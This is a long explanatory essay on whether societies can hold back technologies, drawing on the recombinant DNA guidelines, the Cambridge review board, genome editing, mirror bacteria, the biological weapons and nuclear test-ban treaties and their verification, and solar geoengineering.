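The guidelines needed revising within six months. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA would not make it dangerous. But NIH had written no procedure for changing the rules, so they barely changed until the end of 1978.

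After that the guidelines changed about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces the main changes. NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12 in January 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with the strain, which about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory instead for institutions with NIH funding.

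According to Talbot, laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years by 1983 without any demonstrated harm. That record alone doesn't show whether the original fears were mistaken or the precautions worked. But there was still no visible harm after NIH exempted most of the experiments, which suggests that the early rules were stricter than work with E. coli K-12 required. Nobody could have known this in 1974, though Berg and colleagues acknowledged in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

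### The Cambridge review board

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, crowded into City Hall to argue about Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to keep the work out of the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes high school students opening the hearing with "This Land Is Your Land" and one city official dressed as the American flag. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium.

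The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He appointed ordinary citizens, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a former mayor in the heating oil business, a structural engineer, a social worker and a physician. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that if the board included members from both camps, they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also thought a board of experts would not be neutral, since the dispute had started among scientists and most of those who understood it had already taken sides.

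The board members met twice a week for four months and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Cambridge Day compares them to a jury. None of them had done biological research, but the physician, John Brusch, was a certified specialist in infectious diseases, the kind of expert Fredrickson later wished NIH had consulted. The board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. It won praise from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*).

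Vellucci proposed a complete ban when the council met in February 1977, and lost. He then voted for the board's version, which passed 9 to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2. It required laboratories to try to detect whether their bacteria had escaped into workers, if necessary by checking the workers' intestinal microbes. It also required a community representative on each institution's safety committee. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the laboratory.

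This control became law and applied to everyone in the city, including companies that NIH could not regulate, although the National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. It does not seem to have driven the research away. Harvard went on building its laboratory, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard had not finished the laboratory when the moratorium began, so the moratorium probably delayed little research.

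### Who may decide

Many scientists doubted that the public should have a say. When the NIH advisory committee finished its draft guidelines in December 1975, its chairman telephoned Fredrickson, the NIH director, and was dejected to learn that he wanted a public hearing. Fredrickson thought the hearing was necessary to ease tension and defend the guidelines, but he also feared the "Balkanization" of research, with each town imposing its own rules. He had a point, because a bacterium is equally safe in every town, though towns may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept.

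Winner's proposal to limit technology according to "our best sense of who we are" faces a different difficulty, because a plural society has no single such sense. In Cambridge, some Nobel laureates wanted to do the experiments, others wanted to stop them, and the mayor distrusted Harvard. Citizens who must first agree on what kind of people they are may never decide anything, but if they go ahead without agreeing, whoever speaks for "us" will impose one group's ideals on everyone else.

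Winner answers that people have to work out a shared idea of their society by taking part in decisions like these, with experts and citizens face to face. Cambridge gives this answer some support, since its council split 5 to 4 over a temporary halt but seven months later agreed unanimously on permanent rules. The councillors had to find conditions that both sides could accept, after a process that both sides thought fair, but they did not need to agree on a shared idea of their society.

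The narrow question made agreement easier. Sullivan had asked the board whether the research might harm public health, so its members had no mandate to consider who would own the results or whether people should redesign living things. A board of citizens might find it harder to agree on those questions, where more evidence would not bring the two sides together. The members were independent but unelected, as Sullivan had picked them himself.

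### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar had set an even narrower agenda, which left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings and concentrated on the danger of germs escaping from laboratories. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, criticised this choice in essays published around 2015. They argue that defining the problem as one of laboratory safety made scientists the obvious people to solve it and left the public only to be reassured. They also argue that the neglected questions came back later, for instance in the fight over genetically modified crops, which companies meant to release rather than contain.

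Ownership is a good example. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium that both inventors had asked for. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that inventors could patent living things made in the laboratory. Gene splicing is not inherently political in Winner's sense, because a public laboratory can do it as easily as a private one and nothing in the method requires a patent. But by the time NIH had relaxed its rules about germs, universities and investors had largely settled who would control the technology, a question that neither Asilomar nor the Cambridge board had discussed.

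Berg defended the narrow agenda in *Nature* in 2008. He thought a similar conference on newer issues involving money and religious convictions would end in bitterness and deadlock. He may be right that the scientists could agree in four days only because they left out the hardest questions. That is a good reason for a conference to avoid those questions, but somebody still has to take them up afterwards, and in the 1970s hardly anyone with power did. Asilomar nevertheless became the standard model of scientific restraint, cited even by people who want to pause AI.

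### Winner on the word "risk"

In "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner describes another way a debate can narrow before it starts. The title comes from a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets stuck. Winner thinks environmentalists get stuck in the same way when they agree to discuss "risk".

He compares the word "risk" with "hazard" and "danger". If an open pit lies beside the path that children take to school, people fill it or fence it off without asking what the children gain from it. But people take risks in the hope of gaining something, as investors and gamblers do. So a woman who calls the smoke from a factory a risk has conceded that the smoke must be weighed against some good, and has implied that she gets a share of that good.

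Scientists usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong before they announce that a chemical causes illness, so the chemical is presumed safe until shown to be harmful. Economists then add up the cost of removing it, and psychologists point out that the people complaining about it also drive cars, which are far more dangerous. Each inquiry may be sound, but together they postpone action, and the delay benefits those already polluting. Winner advises calling toxic waste toxic waste and asking what should be done about it. Where factory workers face more danger than executives, he would treat this as a matter of justice, which doesn't require calculating probabilities.

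The argument is convincing for established industries, where doing nothing means that the pollution continues, but it applies less easily to a new technology. In 1974 doing nothing meant not performing the experiment, so scientific uncertainty held back the biologists instead of protecting them.

Winner accepts "risk" as an accurate word for early gene splicing because its effects were so uncertain. He rejects the word for what he expected next, "direct control of the evolution of the human species". He feared that governments would carry over the habits of the first debate and approve any new genetic design unless someone could show a substantial, measurable risk. The history of the guidelines makes this fear reasonable. NIH had limited gene splicing only because it might be unsafe, so once experts decided that it was safe, no official reason for the limits remained. That was the right outcome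 for bacteria in a flask, but safety alone would be a strange basis for deciding whether parents should choose their children's genes.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The people Winner criticizes in the chapter include the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had explained environmentalists' fears by the kind of groups they belonged to, which Winner considered a way of feeling superior to them. Wildavsky later made a better argument against precaution that does not depend on anybody's psychology, in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

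Wildavsky held that nobody can make the world safer by allowing only what is already known to be safe. The same things bring both dangers and benefits, as when a vaccine protects millions and harms a few. People discover these dangers and benefits mostly by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes. A government that demands "trial without error" avoids the harm a new thing might have done but allows the harm it might have prevented, and nobody notices the people it would have saved. Wildavsky also argued that because societies seldom know which danger will come next, they should rely less on anticipating particular disasters and more on general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that help them recover from any disaster.

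The history of gene splicing partly supports him. Bacteria that carry the human insulin gene now produce medicine for millions of people with diabetes, and a long ban would have delayed it. Some of the opposition also hindered research into the risks. In 1977 a plaintiff sued to stop NIH scientists from putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and testing whether the bacteria infected mice. A judge refused to block the experiment, and the scientists found that the virus was far less infectious when spliced into bacteria than on its own. This result helped justify looser rules, and the strictest form of precaution would have prevented the experiment.

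The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, had already raised the main difficulty with trial and error. It works only if the errors are small, because people can't learn from a mistake that destroys them. Wildavsky would reply that large errors are less likely when people make many small trials first. That is often true, but it depends on the technology. A badly designed drug harms the patients who take it, and doctors can withdraw it, but a contagious germ can spread beyond the trial.

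The Asilomar scientists found a sensible compromise between the two positions. They used barriers and weakened bacteria to keep any errors small, then learned by trial and error within this containment. This is also a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because they gained knowledge while the technology was still easy to control. But the approach depends on effective containment, which doesn't help when the intended result is a change in human beings.

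### Heritable genome editing

That question became practical after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing genes. If a scientist edits an early embryo, the resulting person can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in strongly discouraging anyone from trying this in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the procedure was safe enough and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. The second condition went well beyond the Asilomar statement.

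In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had other ways to prevent infection. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, finding that he had practised medicine illegally and that his team had forged ethical approval.

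The 1974 appeal had reached a few laboratories that mostly shared a funder and knew one another's work. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and He Jiankui did not need the approval of the field's leaders. He worked largely in secret and hoped for fame. Other scientists could make him an outcast by condemning his work, but only a state could punish him, and it did so after the children were born.

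The organisers of the 2018 summit condemned He's work but called for a "translational pathway" towards trials, a set of standards that would eventually make heritable editing acceptable. This comes close to what Winner feared, since it treats the remaining obstacles as mainly technical. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists proposed in *Nature* that countries pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the ethical as well as the medical questions, and found broad agreement among its people.

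This proposal at least defines "we" as the citizens of each country. But edited people will travel and have children elsewhere, so one permissive country could make the choice for its neighbours. Most states have been cautious so far. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. By then, however, investors were becoming interested, and later that year a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe.

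### Mirror life

Some biologists have since asked for a limit on mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things on Earth use only one of them. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of such molecules.

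In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through much of the living world, and nobody would know how to remove it. Several of the 38 scientists had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who gave up her work towards one.

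The scientists at Asilomar had solved their problem with containment, but "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argued that containment would not be enough for mirror bacteria. One accident or deliberate release could be irreversible, so Wildavsky's method does not apply. Stopping would also mean giving up unusually little. The paper estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. No patient or company depends on one, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without it. The paper asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror organisms, and NIH had also used funding as leverage.

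The idea quickly gained support in 2025. Scientists and policy experts repeated the call in February at a meeting at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but neither the call nor the recommendation binds any laboratory.

Scientists find it harder to agree about the research that could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a considerable step toward a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to stop before making a mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against restricting research on mirror-image molecules while a mirror cell is still so remote.

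## Treaties on biological weapons and nuclear tests

Biologists who decline to make a mirror bacterium lose little, since no competitor stands to gain much by making one first, but a government that gives up a weapon has to worry that an enemy will build it. Probably the strongest objection to technological limits is that some rival will develop any technology that gives its holder an advantage, so a society that refuses it will sooner or later have to follow or lose out.

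### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The best-known form of the idea that refusing a technology only delays it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and does not predict that anyone will build a particular machine.

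Bostrom argues that funding decisions change only the order in which capabilities arrive. While researchers neglect one line of work, instruments and general knowledge keep improving until even a tiny effort is enough to finish it. Gene editing roughly followed this pattern between the Asilomar conference and He Jiankui's experiment in 2018.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult for people ever to reach, or people might be able to develop something but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban that worked would be a counterexample of the second kind, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that bans cannot work is assuming the conclusion. He allows that someone might find the general idea plausible, doubt that it is strictly true, and look for exceptions.

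Even if the conjecture is true, it is a weaker objection to limits than it first appears. It sets no date, so a ban that held for a century would be consistent with it. It also concerns only what people are able to do, and Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. He adds that the results may depend on which technologies come first. He doesn't explain why somebody will always make that last tiny effort.

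### Dafoe on competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He started from a disagreement among scholars. Those who study one invention closely, as Pinch and Bijker studied the bicycle, find people arguing and making choices, while those who study centuries of change find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because different forces matter at different scales.

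Allan Dafoe uses the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the way competition between groups spreads technologies. Any group can live as it likes for a while, but every way of life needs resources, and groups compete for resources through trade and war. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt it too or risk losing land and markets. After enough generations, most surviving societies have the technology, whether or not anyone wanted this.

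Governments seldom wait for a defeat before they adapt, because they can see their neighbours rearm and imagine the next war. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. Historians of technology often say that a new device opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replied on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

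This determinism is conditional. Dafoe expects it to hold for large groups over long periods, and much less for a single decision over a few years. It requires a technology that gives a real advantage and competition strong enough to put those who abstain at a disadvantage. He thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although a warning about falling behind an adversary can still influence a government.

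Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. He says the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese lost the technology. That is an exaggeration, because feudal lords still kept matchlocks and farmers used them against wild boar. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind European ones. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade, and within about fifteen years a revolution brought in a government determined to modernise. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as Western powers left the country alone.

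The example is good evidence that such pressure exists. It is also somewhat encouraging for supporters of limits, since most people would welcome keeping a dangerous weapon out of use for 200 years. Japan acted alone, whereas a treaty tries to get rivals to hold back together, so that abstaining puts none of them at a disadvantage. Dafoe's mechanism does not rule this out, but it does imply that each party will be tempted to cheat.

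### An illustration with two rivals

An invented example shows how much that temptation matters. Two rival states each choose whether to build a weapon, and the numbers represent how good each outcome is for them.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the state, 4 for the rival |
| The state builds | 4 for the state, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

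If neither side can see what the other is doing, each does better by building. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side doesn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. Both therefore build and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a rival which has been holding back detects secret building in time with probability *p*, and answers by building too. The cheater ends up with 1 if the rival detects it and 4 if not:

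value of cheating = 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Holding back is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *p*, the chance that monitoring catches a cheat, is at least 1/3. Monitoring can therefore be good enough even if it misses more cheats than it catches. But a more useful weapon requires better verification. If building alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 78 percent.

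This calculation is greatly simplified. No government knows *p*, and monitors can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. The example has two parties who value the weapon equally, whereas real treaties have dozens of parties who value it differently. It also assumes that a state that discovers cheating will respond in kind, and that breaking its word doesn't harm a government's reputation.

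It also assumes that each state believes the other is complying. If *p* is one half, a state that thinks its rival is probably cheating does better, on these numbers, to build as well, because it has an even chance of finding out too late. Suspicion can therefore end a limit that both sides were willing to keep.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought them slow, dependent on the weather and hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because biological weapons were cheap, they would mostly help poorer countries. The United States therefore stood to gain little from being the only country to build them, perhaps less than if it and other countries all held back.

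The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on purpose because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. The treaty has 189 parties but no independent body to check whether they comply (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A state that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, had a veto.

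The Soviet Union began a large secret expansion of its biological weapons programme in 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists had persuaded the leadership partly with the promise of gene splicing, whose military uses the organisers of Asilomar left off their agenda. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred strains that resisted antibiotics. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war threatened.

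The first good evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. But two local pathologists had secretly kept their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 Russia allowed Meselson and a team of researchers into the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

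By then insiders had revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to Paris. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately. In January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts obstructed them. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Alibek moved to the United States that year. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors, and the US State Department still accuses it of keeping an offensive programme.

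The huge violation went on for sixteen years before anyone outside had a detailed account of it, and chance played a large part in the discovery. The case also differs from the illustration because the Americans did not start a matching programme once they knew. They had scrapped their own germ weapons after Nixon's decision and saw little use for new ones, so Soviet leaders had little reason to fear such a response even if someone caught them.

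Suspicion of the United States helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, found no trace of a current programme, and began to change his mind. Inspections twenty years earlier might not have persuaded Soviet generals, who had other reasons for wanting the weapons, but they would have removed one of the programme's justifications.

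Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. They had a point, because a weapons plant can easily pass for a vaccine plant. Governments are still discussing what to do instead. In November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must also cover attacks on crops and livestock, as well as risks that AI makes worse.

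The Biological Weapons Convention has been of some use. Dozens of countries have had the skill to make germ weapons, but few are known to have tried, and no government today openly claims a right to them. The Soviet leadership violated the treaty, but it evidently took the norm seriously enough to hide its weapons program behind a fake drug company.

### Three bans on nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion is much harder to disguise as something else, and negotiators have made use of this. In the early 1960s American and Soviet diplomats tried to ban all tests, but underground explosions can look like earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections of suspicious sites to allow. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other with its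 own aircraft, satellites and instruments.

Public fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty, which greatly reduced fallout. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the nuclear powers carried on testing underground, as recounted in *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons. France and China did not sign. France went on testing in the open air until 1974, and China until 1980.

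A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set a limit of 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT) on underground tests. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was still stuck in the US Senate in the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The dispute was partly about geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from a relation of this form, with *a* and *b* measured for each test site:

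magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield)

The cold, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion registered about 0.4 higher on the magnitude scale there. With *b* at about 0.8, an analyst who used the Nevada figures would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three, and a legal Soviet test would look like a violation. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. Better measurement did more to clear the Soviet Union of suspected violations than to expose cheating.

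The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference that negotiated it needed every member's consent, and India blocked the treaty there, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

### How the network detects a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) set up an International Monitoring System of 337 stations and laboratories, which use four techniques. More than 90 percent of these facilities are working, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT") in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

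| Technique | Sites | What the instruments pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground from an underground explosion |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound from an explosion in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, plus 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

When a bomb goes off underground, seismic stations pick up the waves at different times, depending on their distance from it. Analysts in Vienna use the differences to work out where the waves started. Then they have to decide whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more sideways shaking and larger waves along the surface. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than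 anyone can drill.

Seismic waves alone can't show that an explosion was nuclear, since large mining blasts produce them too. The best proof is radioactive xenon, a gas produced by fission that can seep out through cracks in the rock. Wind carries it to the radionuclide stations, and analysts use weather records to trace it to a likely source.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was a useful trial of the monitoring network. The yield was under one kiloton and the network was only partly built, but more than twenty seismic stations recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected radioactive xenon. Nobody found xenon after the country's larger second test, in 2009, but the seismic evidence was clear and North Korea had announced the test.

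A country might hide a small nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, where the air absorbs much of the shock. Under ideal conditions this "decoupling" can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, although digging such a cavity in secret is difficult. American officials allege that China tests this way. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives that aims to make such tests easier to detect.

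Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, says that the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world and that any test by a would-be nuclear power "will be known to all" (WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026)). This is probably true of a test big enough to prove a new weapon, but no distant seismometer could pick out an experiment with the force of a few kilograms of explosive. Such a tiny test also teaches weapon designers much less than a big one, so *p* in the illustration tends to rise with what a violator stands to gain.

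### Testing since 1996

Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996. They have conducted fewer than a dozen tests since, and all the confirmed ones were by countries that never signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India and Pakistan each conducted a short series of tests in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Among the older nuclear powers, the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

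Yet the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The other 35 have ratified, as have 144 countries not on the list, most recently Tonga. Until the remaining nine ratify, the organisation can monitor only from a distance and cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site.

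The big powers' moratorium is voluntary, and it has looked shakier since President Trump announced in late 2025 that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. It was unclear what he had ordered. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought he meant missiles. Russia has said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (Comănescu, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that the country would respond in proportion and called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests altogether. No major power had openly resumed explosive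 testing by then.

### Whether competition rules out limits

Verification matters, but it does not alone determine whether a treaty holds. The biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, was secretly violated on a vast scale, while the nuclear test treaty, which has a monitoring network, has held well. Yet monitoring did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from testing, since they knew everyone would find out and wanted everyone to know. And the United States gave up germ weapons with no way of checking on the Soviet Union. Verification matters most to a state that is tempted to cheat but would rather not lose the agreement.

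Military usefulness explains more of the pattern. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so a ban preserves an American lead. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that if the United States resumed full tests, specialists expected other countries to follow, which would give them a chance to catch up. A country without a proven bomb has much more to gain from a test, and such countries did most of the testing after 1996. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about whether biological weapons were worth having, and only the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale.

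The added effect of norms is harder to judge. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998 although no treaty binds them, perhaps because they respect the norm, fear sanctions, or are satisfied with the results they already have. The norm against biological weapons did not stop Soviet leaders from developing them, but it did make them hide the programme, which left them dependent on the silence of tens of thousands of people. Pasechnik's defection shows how fragile that secrecy was. Still, a closed state can keep such a secret far longer than one where reporters and opposition politicians can ask questions freely, so a ban without inspectors favours unaccountable governments.

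Two treaties are too few to test Dafoe's theory, especially since one bans a class of weapons and the other bans only a way of developing weapons. But they are evidence against the claim that rivals always build whatever gives them an advantage. Rivals accepted limits where the advantage was modest or where they could monitor one another, and they paid to comply. The United States spends billions of dollars a year on supercomputers and laboratory experiments to keep its warheads reliable without test explosions. Finding another route to the same capability is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture. Biological weapons do not contradict it either, since many states could make them and nearly all choose not to.

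Dafoe could fairly reply that he was writing about the long run, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for only 51 years, about a quarter as long as Tokugawa Japan held out.

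## Solar geoengineering and surveys of technologies held back

No treaty bans solar geoengineering, and its supporters expect it to save the world trillions of dollars, yet nobody has used it on a large scale. For this reason it often appears in surveys of how frequently people turn down tempting technologies.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the leading proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another substance high above the weather to create a thin haze of reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to the economics paper *The Geoengineering Put* (2026). Another method, marine cloud brightening,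 would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them more reflective.

### What it might be worth

A stratospheric haze looks cheap because a fairly small amount of material can cool the whole planet. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) cites cost estimates from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives a higher figure, about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* projects that a planet-wide programme would need specialised aircraft and tens of billions of dollars a year.

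Jeffrey Heninger estimated what the world stands to lose by refusing the technology in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Heninger assumed that the particles would prevent most of the damage from climate change, a benefit of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. He put the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly slower crop growth, at about $100 billion or less. The calculation is simple:

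net benefit = avoided climate damage − direct cost − indirect cost

With the least favourable number from each range, the net benefit is 1,000 − 10 − 100, or $890 billion a year.

Nearly all of this depends on the estimate of avoided damage. The particles would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans. Heninger counts stopping sea-level rise among the benefits, but Poulin reports doubts that the particles would do so. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, describes the effects of climate change on human societies as marginal so far. The estimate is also for mid-century, so it does not measure what the world has already lost.

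A single government would gain much less from solar geoengineering than the world as a whole. Heninger estimated that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year more, on net, than under its present climate policies. He thought a coastal city would do better to build levees, and that an oil company would gain little, if anything.

### Who would control it

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 3°C, but particles hold the warming to 1.5°C. If a war grounded the aircraft for good, most of the other 1.5°C would arrive within a decade or two, far too fast for many farms and forests to adapt. Climate scientists call this termination shock. Poulin lists the quick return to earlier conditions as an argument both for and against the technology. Both arguments are right, because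 stopping is easy when the particles offset little warming and becomes more dangerous as they offset more.

Solar geoengineering comes close to being inherently political in Winner's sense. It needs an organisation that can keep working for decades, through wars and changes of government, and can choose one level of haze for people who may want different levels and could not opt out. The technology does not determine who would run the organisation, which could be a large group of countries or a single great power.

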